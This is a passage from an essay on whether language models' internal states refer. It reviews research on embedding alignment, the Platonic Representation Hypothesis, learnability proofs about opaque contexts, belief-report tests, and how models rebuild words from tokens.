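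Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did something similar for whole passages. An embedding model turns a passage into a single vector, and different models produce incompatible vectors. Jha and colleagues trained a translator called vec2vec on a million passages for each of two models, with no overlap between the sets. They trained it to produce vectors that a second network could not distinguish from real ones, to recover the original vector after translating it into the other model's space and back, and to preserve the similarities between passages.

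They tested the translator on new passages in batches of 8,192. For one pair of models, GTR and GTE, they ranked all the GTE vectors in a batch by similarity to a given GTR vector. Without translation, the vector for the same passage ranked 4,081st on average, about what chance would give. After translation, it ranked second or third on average and first for 93% of passages. When they translated in the other direction and dropped the requirement to preserve similarities, the results fell back to chance. The translator therefore depended on the structure of the two spaces.

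The results were much weaker for CLIP, a model trained partly on images. When GTR's vectors were translated into CLIP's space, the nearest vector was the right one for only 13% of passages, and for GTE's vectors it almost never was. On medical records, which differ greatly from the passages used in training, the share ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the models. Even a perfect translation between two text models would leave both in the octopus's position, because neither could help the other identify a coconut.

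### Whether text and images converge

A match between text and images seems more promising, because cameras take pictures of actual dogs. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as models grow, their internal states converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data the models were trained on. The name comes from Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. Their main evidence was that larger language models more closely match vision models in which items they represent as similar.

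They measured this with 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, a vision model finds the ten most similar pictures and a language model finds the ten most similar captions. The score is the share of neighbors the two lists have in common, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists.

Two papers from 2026 weaken this evidence. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that some common measures of similarity give higher scores to larger models even when there is no real similarity to detect. Wider models have longer vectors, which raises the similarity expected by chance, and deeper models offer more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. They estimated these effects by shuffling the captions among the pictures, then corrected the scores for them. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45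 for a measure that compares the overall arrangement of all items, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbor score. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbors but not on how far apart the items are.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue that even this agreement is coarse. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, the nearest neighbor of a car may be any other car. In a larger collection, a vision model can match it to a car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the agreement score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two text models or two image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Recent language models also stopped following the upward trend when the researchers ranked them by reasoning ability.

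Captions leave out much of what a picture contains, so low alignment scores might reflect poor descriptions. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) argues that tests with a single caption per scene understate the alignment, even for models that represent the scene identically. This criticism of the scores is fair, but Koepke and colleagues tried descriptions of up to 500 words, and alignment leveled off at 100 to 250 words, still well below the alignment between two vision models.

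A shared design can produce high similarity scores even in models that have learned nothing, so some of the similarity between trained models may not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.864 between language models with random parameters, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. More data doesn't guarantee convergence. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) found that what a model learns to treat as alike, called its "views", matters more. With poorly chosen views, increasing the data from 0.41 million to 50.9 million images left alignment at about 0.055.

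The best evidence for convergence comes from altering models rather than comparing them. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed, for each word, the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce it. They then looked for a way to map these directions from a language model into Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, using only a rotation, which leaves lengths and angles unchanged. They fitted the rotation on 1,446 words and tested it on others.

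In one test, researchers showed Qwen3-VL two photographs of the same kind of object side by side, such as two dogs. They added the rotated difference between the language model's directions for "elephant" and "dog" to one half. Across many such pairs of words, Qwen3-VL named the new object in that half 92% of the time, compared with 0.05% without the change. Using controls with randomized layers, the researchers also found that learning contributed to the similarity between language models.

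This is impressive, since most of the language models in the test had never processed an image, but Qwen3-VL had learned from pictures paired with text. When Murphy and Brostow used image classifiers trained without any text, the rotated directions had only 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own directions, and two-thirds of that effect was shared with related categories. The shared structure again seems coarse. The method also relied on knowing which words corresponded, because the researchers fitted the rotation on matched pairs.

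### From resemblance to reference

Søgaard distinguishes weak from strong referential semantics. A model has weak referential semantics if its states correspond to some representation of the world, such as the states of a vision model or measurements of brain activity. It has strong referential semantics if its states are connected to the world itself. Søgaard claims experimental support only for the weak kind, and argues that people generally have no direct access to the world either.

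In Kaplan's terms, these experiments measure resemblance. (Kaplan was writing about pictures and names, so applying his distinction to vectors goes beyond his text.) Resemblance alone doesn't settle which twin a portrait is of or what a vector is about. If a distant planet had animals just like dogs and people who wrote about them just as we do, a model trained there could have the same vectors as ours. The two models would then be equally good matches for a vision model trained on photographs of our dogs.

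The order of events matters too, as it did for the drawing of Santa Claus. If a language model's vector for "dog" wasn't about dogs yesterday, it is hard to see how it could come to be about them today because someone trained a separate vision model. If engineers connected the two models, the combined system would have a link to dogs through its camera, but it would be a new system.

Kaplan sets three conditions for representing a person, and matching structure could at best help with denotation and perhaps vividness, but not with origin. Even denotation is in doubt, because a description picks someone out only if its words already refer, and Putnam argues that we can reinterpret all of them at once.

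So something must make distance in kilometers the correct reading rather than its rearranged counterpart. David Lewis suggested that some relations are more natural than others, and that if two readings fit our words equally well, the correct one uses the more natural relations. This would rule out the new reading of "is north of" for models as well as for people. But it requires an objective ranking of relations, and it wouldn't distinguish our dogs from their duplicates on the distant planet.

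Søgaard appeals instead to Nicholas Shea's requirement that the system use the correspondence and that the correspondence directly explain the system's success. This excludes similarities that only an observer would notice. Søgaard cites studies in which language models performed better when their structure was closer to that of other languages or knowledge bases. But Frances Egan objects that what counts as a direct explanation depends partly on our interests. In a model trained only to predict text, a map of Europe is useful because it matches what people write about European cities. To explain why matching the text helps the model get the cities right, we must mention the people who visited and measured those cities.

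*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that, without a stronger criterion for what fixes content, the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for representation. When a state refers to a person, an animal or a city, the obvious candidate for that criterion is a causal link to the referent, through sensors or through the people who wrote the training text.

Numbers may be an exception, because they can't cause anything. Quine held that any endless series with the right structure can serve as the numbers, so that being nine is just having the right place in such a series. If he was right, a model that counts and calculates correctly isn't missing a link to some further object. Reference by structure alone would then be more plausible for its state for "nine" than for its state for "Yuri Gagarin".

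## Experiments on sentences where substitution fails

A system that has learned that "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space" stand for the same man still has to learn when it can substitute one for the other. The substitution doesn't change whether "Yuri Gagarin was born in Klushino" is true, but it can change whether "Mary has read that Yuri Gagarin was born in Klushino" is true. Computer scientists have studied whether text contains enough evidence to learn this difference, first by proving theorems and then by testing models.

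### What a learner can find out by asking

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines a claim by Bender and Koller, who doubted that anyone could learn what programs do from code alone, because code doesn't specify how it is run. Critics pointed out that programmers also write tests of their own work. The line "assert x == 3" after "x = 3" shows a reader that "x" and "3" have the same value there, since programmers mostly write tests that they expect to pass. English sentences like "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" provide similar evidence.

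To find the limits of such evidence, Merrill and colleagues imagined a learner with far more of it than any text contains. The learner can ask an oracle, an imaginary device that is always right, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, but it can't ask what the values are. The context is the text on either side of the expression, so in "2+6+4" the expression "2+6" has nothing before it and "+4" after it.

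The learner then produces a representation of each expression. A second program receives two of these representations and a context, and must decide without further questions whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. Merrill and colleagues call a class of languages emulatable if one learner and one such program can do this for every language in the class.

A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value in every context where it has a value at all. Simple arithmetic is strongly transparent because "2+6" is always eight. Python is not, because "x" can be 2 in one program and 5 in another.

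Their positive result is that strongly transparent languages are emulatable. The learner lists all possible strings, shortest first, and uses the oracle to test each one until it finds a string with the same value as the given expression. That string's position in the list becomes the expression's representation. For "2+2" and "1+3" the search stops at "4" both times, so both expressions get the same number, and the second program only has to compare the numbers. Because values never depend on context, a match found once holds everywhere.

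The negative result uses short Python programs with a visible number n and a hidden number M. The function leq() returns "True" if n is less than M. M is fixed within each language but differs between languages, and in one of them it is infinite. Suppose the learner asks whether "leq()" and "True" have the same value when n is 10, 500 and 70,000, and the oracle answers yes each time. M could still be either infinite or 70,001. Further yes answers for larger values of n would only raise the smallest finite M that is still possible, so no learner that asks finitely many questions can be right about all these languages.

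This standard is demanding because it allows no mistakes in infinitely many contexts, and a person who didn't know M would fail it too. The proof also doesn't show that every language without strong transparency is impossible to learn, since a learner could memorize the values in a small enough one. Merrill and colleagues proved nothing about English, though they expected it to be harder than code.

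One of their extensions is closer to the problem of belief. Suppose many authors with different views of the world wrote the text, and the oracle reports a match whenever at least one author would give two expressions the same value. Merrill and colleagues count a claim as true for the group if at least one author accepts it. If one author rejects two claims and another accepts only the second, the oracle reports a match, although only the second claim is true for the group. It would also report a match if both authors rejected both claims. Even unlimited questions can't separate these cases. The text used to train language models also comes from authors who disagree.

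Real text has no oracle, but it may contain other clues. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) describes a later proposal by Merrill and colleagues that relies on speakers' dislike of repeating themselves. Adding "Rex is a dog" after "Rex is a poodle" gives no new information, just as saying "Rex is a dog" twice gives none. If speakers weigh effort against information as the proposal assumes, we could calculate from the probabilities of such sequences whether one sentence entails another.

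### Opacity and transparency

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) connected this work with Quine's in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*. They proved that a compositional language, in which the values of a sentence's parts determine the sentence's value, can't be strongly transparent if it has referentially opaque contexts. Their example is "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero", which can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false, because Lois doesn't know that Superman is Clark Kent.

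The proof assumes that English is both compositional and strongly transparent, and derives a contradiction:

1. The value of "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" depends only on the values that "Lois Lane believes", "Superman" and "is a hero" have in that sentence (compositionality).
2. Those are the values the three expressions have on their own (strong transparency).
3. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" have the same value on their own, so exchanging them changes none of the three values.
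4. The two sentences about Lois therefore have the same value, which contradicts the assumption that the context is opaque.

Wu and colleagues don't compare their proof with Kaplan's two strategies, but the proof helps show how the strategies differ. Frege would reject step 2, because he thought that "Superman" in a belief report refers to something other than its usual referent. If the name's occurrence is accidental, like "nine" in "canines", the name has no value in the sentence. Strong transparency allows this, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because the theorem requires both names to have a value in the context. We could also reject step 3 by taking a name's value to include how the name presents its object, an option that Wu and colleagues mention and set aside.

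So opacity rules out strong transparency only if the name contributes something to the belief report. Even then, English could still be learnable in some other way, though the positive result would no longer guarantee that it is.

### Two artificial logics

Wu and colleagues then tested how much transparency matters in practice. They built a small logic from T (true), F (false), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not), with sentences averaging about 49 tokens. They trained two models from scratch, each with about 87 million parameters, on some 819 million equations between sentences with the same truth value, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F). One model used the design of GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and the other used that of RoBERTa, which fills in missing tokens. T and F never stood alone on one side of an equation, so no equation directly labeled a sentence as true.

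For comparison, they altered the logic so that it was no longer strongly transparent. The grammar stayed the same, but (¬T) now also turned every T in the neighbouring expression into an F, and (¬F) turned every F into a T. In the original logic, ((¬T) ∨ (T ∧ T)) is true because (T ∧ T) is true. In the altered logic, (¬T) makes (T ∧ T) mean (F ∧ F), so the whole sentence is false.

Wu and colleagues used probes to predict, from the models' vectors for two new sentences, whether the sentences had the same truth value. Guessing would be right half the time. One probe was simple, and the other was more flexible because it could give some tokens more weight than others. They also tested the models directly by checking whether the models assigned a higher probability to T or F where each was correct.

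| Accuracy | GPT-2 style, transparent | GPT-2 style, altered | RoBERTa style, transparent | RoBERTa style, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 98.8% | 79.9% | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Flexible probe | 100.0% | 82.5% | 63.8% | 49.7% |
| Direct test | 97.0% | 91.1% | 95.4% | 50.4% |

Without transparency, the GPT-2-style model did worse but stayed well above chance. It averaged 82.5% over five probes, one of which stayed at about 50%. The RoBERTa-style model fell to chance on everything.

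A probe can miss information that a model uses. On the transparent logic, the simple probe of the RoBERTa-style model's vectors scored 50.1%, about chance, yet the model itself gave the right truth value 95.4% of the time.

The GPT-2-style model's success also depended on which equations Wu and colleagues included in its training text. When they included only equations of the form a = b, the simple probe scored 50.5%. Adding the reversed equations, b = a, didn't help. Adding a = a and b = b raised the score to 92.7%, and adding all three gave the 98.8% in the table. Ordinary English contains few sentences like "Corgis are Corgis", and Wu and colleagues suggest this could be one reason models do worse on English.

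The altered logic doesn't closely resemble belief reports, though, because a reader can work out a sentence's truth value from the sentence alone, whereas the truth of a belief report about Lois depends on what Lois knows.

### GPT-2 and BERT on English

The English test used GPT-2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and BERT-large, with 340 million. Both were already old at the time and are tiny by 2026 standards. Wu and colleagues made pairs of sentences that were identical except that one used a name and the other used a description of the same thing. They then trained the simple probe to predict whether the two sentences were equivalent.

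They first checked that the models had linked each name with its description by asking them to complete sentences such as "The official language of Laos is known as". They kept 1,606 facts that GPT-2-XL could complete and 2,962 that BERT-large could. The example in their paper is Yuri Gagarin and "the first person in space", but the facts that passed this check were about languages, religions and capitals. A typical pair would be "She wants to speak Lao" and "She wants to speak the official language of Laos".

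Wu and colleagues set the right answer for each pair according to its verb. They labelled pairs with verbs like "starts", "stops" and "managed" equivalent, and pairs with verbs like "wants", "hopes" and "suggested" non-equivalent. Their list did not include "believes", the verb in most of the philosophical examples.

The probe was right 100% of the time on simple sentences for both models. But every pair with "wants" had the same label, so the probe could get a perfect score by recognizing the verb, without using the names.

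To prevent this, Wu and colleagues joined two clauses, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin". Replacing "Lao" with "the official language of Laos" gives an equivalent sentence, but replacing "Yuri Gagarin" with "the first person in space" does not. Both pairs of sentences contain both verbs, so the probe must detect which clause changed to tell the pairs apart. Its accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large. With GPT-2-XL, the probe called most pairs equivalent whichever clause changed, rather than guessing at random, so it got 85.3% of the equivalent pairs right and only 15.5% of the others.

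In a second test, which used no probe, Wu and colleagues measured the similarity of the two vectors in each pair, expecting equivalent sentences to have more similar vectors. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of verb, but noted that this doesn't prove there is none.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. The probe received one vector per sentence, and GPT-2-XL was not trained to put the information needed to compare sentences into its last vector. The logic models were trained only on equivalence, so their vectors were much more likely to contain it in a form that a simple probe could read. Even with these models, the probe failed to detect information that the RoBERTa-style model had.

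Finally, Wu and colleagues further trained each entire model on the two-clause sentences. After 10,000 examples the probe still performed at chance, but with enough examples its accuracy came close to 100% for both models. They warn that the models may have found some subtler shortcut, but the result makes it hard to argue that networks of this kind could never make the distinction.

### Which answers are right

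Wu and colleagues defend the label for "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" with a story. The woman is Gagarin's neighbour and wants to have him over for dinner. She believes the Earth is flat, has no interest in space and doesn't know he has been there. She would say that she wants to meet Gagarin, but not that she wants to meet the first person in space.

But in this story there is someone she wants to meet, and he is the first person in space. A friend who knew her plans could tell Gagarin's colleagues, "She wants to meet the first person in space, and she has no idea that's who he is." On this reading, which Quine calls relational, swapping the terms preserves truth, so the two sentences are equivalent. Wu and colleagues concede that people without training would probably judge such pairs equivalent too, so the probe's results may match ordinary speakers' judgments where it classified most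 of the pairs as equivalent.

Some evidence supports their labels. Kamath and Bradford (2023), in *Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?*, cite an experiment by Zhang and Davidson in which English speakers accepted the notional (de dicto) reading more reliably than the relational (de re) one. But a sentence with a preferred reading still has the other reading, so a test that allows only one right answer should include text that rules the other reading out.

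The "equivalent" label is also a problem, because Wu and colleagues explain opacity as a difference in truth conditions, the circumstances in which a sentence would be true. By that standard, "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are not equivalent, because Laos could have chosen another official language. The labels make sense if we hold fixed that Lao is the official language and ask whether one sentence could still be true without the other. Anyone who speaks Lao then speaks the official language of Laos, but someone can want to speak Lao without wanting to speak it under the description "the official language of Laos".

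The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the inference to "Lois Lane believes that Clark Kent can fly" dubious but treats the example as controversial. Some philosophers accept the inference and say that Lois has this belief but doesn't recognize it when someone puts it in those words.

Kamath and Bradford avoided some of these difficulties by testing whether a model is sensitive to both the notional and the relational readings of a belief report. They used sentences like "Mary believes that a dentist is singing. I met her", in which "her" could refer to Mary or to the dentist. The pronoun can refer to the dentist on the relational reading, which implies that there is one, but on the notional reading there may be no dentist to meet. The test is therefore closer to existential generalization, the step from the belief report to "There is someone Mary believes is singing", than to substitution.

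They gave about a million such texts to a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had trained to resolve pronouns. The model favored "Mary" more after "believes" than after verbs of perception like "sees", and more after "a dentist" than after "that dentist". The theory predicts both effects. But "that dentist" refers to a particular person, so the choice between "believes" and "sees" should matter much less after it than after "a dentist". It mattered about as much in both cases. The model had learned each cue separately but not how they combine, which is more than Wu and colleagues found but less than a reader of English knows.

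### Newer models on false beliefs

In the best-known test of newer models, Suzgun and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), when a user began with "I believe that", models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one. They corrected the belief instead of confirming that the user held it. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, according to Pablo Haya Coll, a researcher at the Autonomous University of Madrid. Their developers have since replaced all three.

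This test checks another, related criterion of Chisholm's, that a belief report can be true whether or not the belief is. It doesn't exchange two names for the same thing. A model that denies that someone believes a falsehood treats "Do I believe that X?" as "Is it true that X?"

The results for other people's beliefs suggest that the models can distinguish belief from fact. When the sentence began with "Mary believes that", accuracy fell by only 1.6% in the newer models, compared with 15.5% in the older ones. A model that couldn't make the distinction should have done as badly on Mary's beliefs as on the user's.

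Nguyen and Salim (2026) followed this up in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, testing ten openly available models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families. They used 500 true and 500 false statements and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions. A question might read "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?", and the right answer was always yes.

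With "believe", the models did 28 percentage points better on true statements than on false ones. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" the models did 14 points better on false statements. The five largest models were right at least 73% of the time when the user claimed to be 80% confident or less, but their accuracy on false statements dropped by 18 to 48 points when the user claimed to be 100% confident.

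A model that was really judging whether the user's attitude was reasonable would produce much the same pattern, because it is reasonable to doubt a falsehood and unreasonable to be certain of one. Many people would also say that you can't remember, even vaguely, something that never happened. On that view, "no" is a defensible answer to "Do I vaguely remember that X?" when X is false, and part of the 50-point gap comes from the scoring.

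Nguyen and Salim call the error "task confusion". In a sample of the written reasoning, another model classified 42.9% as mainly checking whether the statement was true. On false statements, answers that followed such checking were right 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the rest. To test whether the checking caused the errors, the researchers added an instruction that required, allowed or forbade it. The table shows accuracy on false statements.

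| Expression | No instruction | Checking required | Checking allowed | Checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 39.3% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 59.1% | 81.5% |
| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 72.0% | 80.6% |

A single sentence of instruction can't teach a model what "believe" means, so these models must already have had most of the ability. Even with the best instruction, they still made mistakes on about a fifth of the false statements. Nguyen and Salim also tried reducing a model's attention to the statement while it answered. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false statements from 59% to 71%, but did little for most of the other models. Nguyen and Salim did not test the leading commercial models, which may behave differently.

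*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tests beliefs with stories in which one character puts an object in one place, such as a box, and a second character moves it to another, such as a basket. The first character either sees the move or doesn't. Each story ends with an unfinished sentence, like "John believes the book is in the" or "John looks for the book in the", which the model has to continue. The 192 versions also vary which place is mentioned first and which is mentioned last, so that a model can't succeed by repeating the most recent one.

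The study covered 41 openly available models. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), which looks for the mechanism behind such answers inside models, reports that larger models were more sensitive to what the character knew, but that patterns in language did not fully explain how people respond to the same stories. These stories too need only one name for each object, since John is wrong about where the book is but not about which book it is.

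### Quotation and two names for one thing

A full substitution test needs one thing with two names and someone who knows only one of the names. *CogToM* (2026), a collection of tests of how models reason about minds, comes close with a category for mistakes about what something is. Suppose the thing on the table is a candle that looks exactly like an apple. Anna sees it and believes that the thing on the table is good to eat, but it would be odd to say that she believes candles are good to eat.

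Some critics argue that language models can never handle sentences where substitution fails. *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (2024) uses the sentence "It will always be the case that ___ is 5". This is true with "2 + 3" in the gap, but not with "the number of UN countries with veto power", since that number could change. The paper reports that a language model drew wrong inferences in such cases. *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (2024) predicts that language models will always fail to draw the correct inferences in many contexts. Both papers attribute these failures to neural networks being "purely extensional", meaning that they work only with what expressions stand for and can't use how the expressions present it.

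A few wrong inferences are weak evidence for a claim about all neural networks, and the claim also gets the design of language models backwards. A model starts with different vectors for "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain", as it does for "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star", and has to learn to connect the expressions in each pair. The further training by Wu and colleagues is also evidence against the claim.

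Researchers have studied quotation even less. *Speaking of Language* (2026) lists as open questions how well models distinguish using a word from mentioning it, as in "'Cicero' has six letters," and whether their internal states reflect the distinction. It also raises the question of whether models recognize that someone who quotes a statement may not agree with it.

As with the swap, a researcher should first check that the model connects the two names. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) explains why connecting names can be hard. "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" refer to the same rugby team, although the names share few words, while "Obama" can refer to either Barack or Michelle. A model that takes one team for two will not treat its names as interchangeable in any sentence, and so will seem to understand belief reports perfectly.

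The two-clause sentences in Wu and colleagues' test removed one shortcut, but a better control would keep the verb the same and change only what the person knows. For example, Mary could have read in two stories that Yuri Gagarin was born in Klushino, but know only in one of them that he was the first person in space. In the other, she has never heard who was. The question in both is whether she would agree that the first person in space was born in Klushino. The names, verb and question are the same, so a model that answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other must have used the information about Mary. Asking what she would agree to also avoids the relational reading, on which "yes" would be right in both stories.

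### Why correct answers don't establish reference

Passing every version of this test would show little about whether a model's states refer, as the learner in Merrill and colleagues' positive result illustrates. That learner is never wrong about whether two expressions have the same value, but it represents "2+2" by the position of a string in a list. It learned only from an oracle that reports whether values are the same. If we paired each value with a different one, as Putnam paired cats with cherries, the oracle would give the same answers and the learner would form the same representations. So its success can't show that its representation of "2+2" stands for the number four rather than for whatever we paired with four.

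Merrill and colleagues accept this limit. They write that if meaning is a matter of which object an expression picks out, a system without any link to the world can't understand meaning "in a direct sense". They study whether it can reproduce the relations between meanings. Wu and colleagues likewise take an inferential view, on which a model understands a language if it can work out how the language's expressions are related.

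Belief reports require a longer record of the same kind, as the lookup table for Gagarin showed. If the learner also recorded which names each person treats as naming the same thing, it could answer questions about what Lois believes under each name, even though there is no hero for those names to refer to.

Experiments that seem to test reference have the same limitation. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) distinguishes tasks that depend on relations between meanings from "extensional" tasks, in which a model must find what a description refers to. But when a model reads a description of a person and answers with a name, it has produced one expression in response to another, and this doesn't establish whether the name refers to anyone.

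These experiments also examine the wrong thing for deciding whether a name's state is accidental, shifted or ordinary. Suzgun and colleagues, like Nguyen and Salim in most of their work, looked at the models' answers. Wu and colleagues examined an internal vector, but it represented a whole sentence, so it mixed the name's contribution with those of the verb and the other words. If a model answers differently about Mary in the two stories, something in it must record what she knows, but that record could be in the states for "Mary" or "agree" while the state for "the first person in space" is the same in both.

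## How models treat word fragments and words as strings

Many words reach a language model in pieces, so researchers have studied how the model assembles them to find out what a single word contributes. The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, usually builds its vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the pair that most often occurs side by side. A rarer word stays split wherever the merging stopped. Llama-2-7b, for example, receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Here "he" and "astern" are accidental occurrences, like "nine" in "canines", since "northeastern" has nothing to do with a pronoun or the back of a ship.

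A word fragment is sometimes the same token as an unrelated word, much as "canines" contains "nine". Llama's tokenizer marks tokens that begin a word, so the "he" inside "northeastern" is not the token for the pronoun. But "patrolling" becomes "pat" and "rolling", and because "pat" begins the word, it is the same token, with the same starting vector, as the verb in "pat the dog". A token's vector never depends on later tokens, so the model can't take into account that this "pat" isn't the verb until it reaches "rolling".

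### How information about fragments fades

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, used probes to find out what the state for a word's last token contains. Each probe took one internal state and predicted either that state's own token, one of the three before it, or the next one. The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer and position, on 428,000 tokens of varied text. If a probe can predict "he" from the state for "astern", that state still carries information about the previous fragment.

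For most tokens, the probes' accuracy fell gradually from layer to layer. At the last token of a word split into several tokens, it dropped sharply in the early layers, both for identifying that token and for identifying the ones before it. If "northeastern" follows this pattern, probes can at first identify "astern" from its state, along with the two tokens before it, "ort" and "he". Several layers later, they can no longer identify any of the three.

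Multi-word names showed the same effect, so the state for "Wars" in "Star Wars" soon loses the information that the previous token was "Star". The first and middle tokens of names lost much less information about the token before them. Single-token names kept almost all of it, so the loss doesn't happen just because a name has ended.

Feucht and colleagues took the fading as a sign that the model was replacing the fragments with a representation of the whole word. They used it to score any stretch of text. The score rises when information about tokens inside the stretch disappears between layers 1 and 9, and falls when information about tokens outside it disappears. "Calgary", for example, consists of the tokens "Cal", "g" and "ary". The stretch "gary" scores lower because the state for "g" loses information about "Cal", which is outside the stretch.

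On 500 Wikipedia articles, this method picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b, of which 44.9% were words or names. It missed more than 98% of the words that were split into several pieces. For the newer Llama-3-8b, which has a vocabulary four times as large, only 5% of the sequences were words or names. Some of the others were stock phrases like "thank you for your understanding".

Llama-2-7b's highest-scoring strings included "enn State" (Penn State without its P) and a row of 72 equals signs. Neither is a unit of meaning, so a high score doesn't show that a model has identified one. The fading could just mark strings that often occurred together in training.

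### Rebuilding the whole word

*From Tokens to Words* (2024), whose first author, Guy Kaplan, is not the philosopher, examined what replaces the fragments. The researchers took the state for a word's last token and inserted it where the word would normally be in a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7b wrote out the complete word in up to 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. Most words were decodable after three to five layers and some took as many as 15, but about 23% were not decodable at any layer.

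"Erasure" is therefore too strong a term. If a model can write out every piece of a word from one vector, that vector must still identify the word, even if a simple probe can no longer read the pieces from it.

Repeating a word like "quadruropic" doesn't require knowing what it means. Another experiment comes closer to testing whether the model uses a word's meaning. The researchers took country names that are normally single tokens, split each into two, and asked the model for the capitals. It got 88% right. They then removed the contributions that matched the country's whole name from the feedforward layers, which process each token's vector separately. This affected only about 5% of these layers, but accuracy fell to 41%, compared with 74% when they removed the same number of contributions at random. So the model needed the rebuilt word to answer questions about the country as well as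 to repeat its name.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process in more detail, again by splitting words that are normally single tokens, and compared the state for the last fragment with the state for the intact word. After "ad|vanced", Llama-2-7b made nearly the same predictions as after "advanced", such as "technology". After "advance|d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word like "draft" or "diet". This is a single example, but a surprising one, because the model failed on the split that follows English grammar. A model that worked out a word's meaning from the meanings of its parts should have done better on "advance|d" than on "ad|vanced".

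They also compared pairs of words with the same last fragment, such as "po|or", which the model rebuilt well, and "err|or", which it rebuilt badly. They took the output of the model's second-layer attention for "po|or" and put it into the calculation for "err|or". Across 6,409 such pairs, this change closed 53% of the gap between the state for the second word's last fragment and a successful reconstruction of the first word. It had about an eighth of the effect on ordinary phrases like "the cat" and "a cat", where there was no word to rebuild.

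Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested. Attention carries information from the earlier fragments to the last one, and then a feedforward layer combines it with the last fragment's own vector. When they gradually increased the feedforward layer's output, the reconstruction improved gradually rather than all at once. *From Tokens to Words* calls the store of rebuilt words an "inner lexicon", but this result suggests that the model doesn't look words up one entry at a time. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports that models also rebuild words from text supplied one character at a time, so the process doesn't depend on the usual fragments.

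### What a bare word list could do

A spell-checker contains only a list of words, without their meanings, yet it can recognize "northeastern" as a word and ignore the "he" inside it. Much of the evidence so far would also fit a model that had compiled a similar list from statistics.

*From Tokens to Words* ran its best-controlled test on 10,000 English words that Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits into pieces. It shuffled the pieces to make nonwords, keeping pieces that ended real words, such as "ing", at the end. A classifier then judged whether the model's internal state at each last piece came from a word or a nonword, using the four most similar states with known labels. It was right 89% of the time at the best layer. Accuracy was only 61% at the second-to-last piece, although that piece occurs with its adjacent pieces just as often, so the state at the last piece seems to reflect that a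 whole word is complete.

A spell-checker would do better than 89%, however. The classifier's mistakes also look like those of a list built from experience. It classed the rare word "Unitarianism" as a nonword and accepted "nonwith" as a word.

When a model drops the usual meaning of "pat" in "patrolling", it is sensitive to the difference between accidental and meaningful occurrences. This requires having learned that "pat" and "rolling" often form a unit, but not knowing what a patrol is. The experiment with capitals shows that the model has more than a list of such units, because the rebuilt names gave it access to facts. But an encyclopedia's index also connects names with facts, and this leaves open what makes its entries about countries.

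### Copying words and copying meanings

To handle both sentences that use a word and sentences that mention it, such as "'Cicero' has six letters", a model needs information about the word's meaning and about the word as a string.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that models process the two separately. It identifies two kinds of attention heads (sets of attention weights that work in parallel within a layer) that help a model copy earlier text. Token heads attend to the next token that the model should copy, while concept heads attend to the end of the next word, where the state for the whole word forms. If a model were about to copy "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", a token head would attend to "w" and a concept head to "wing".

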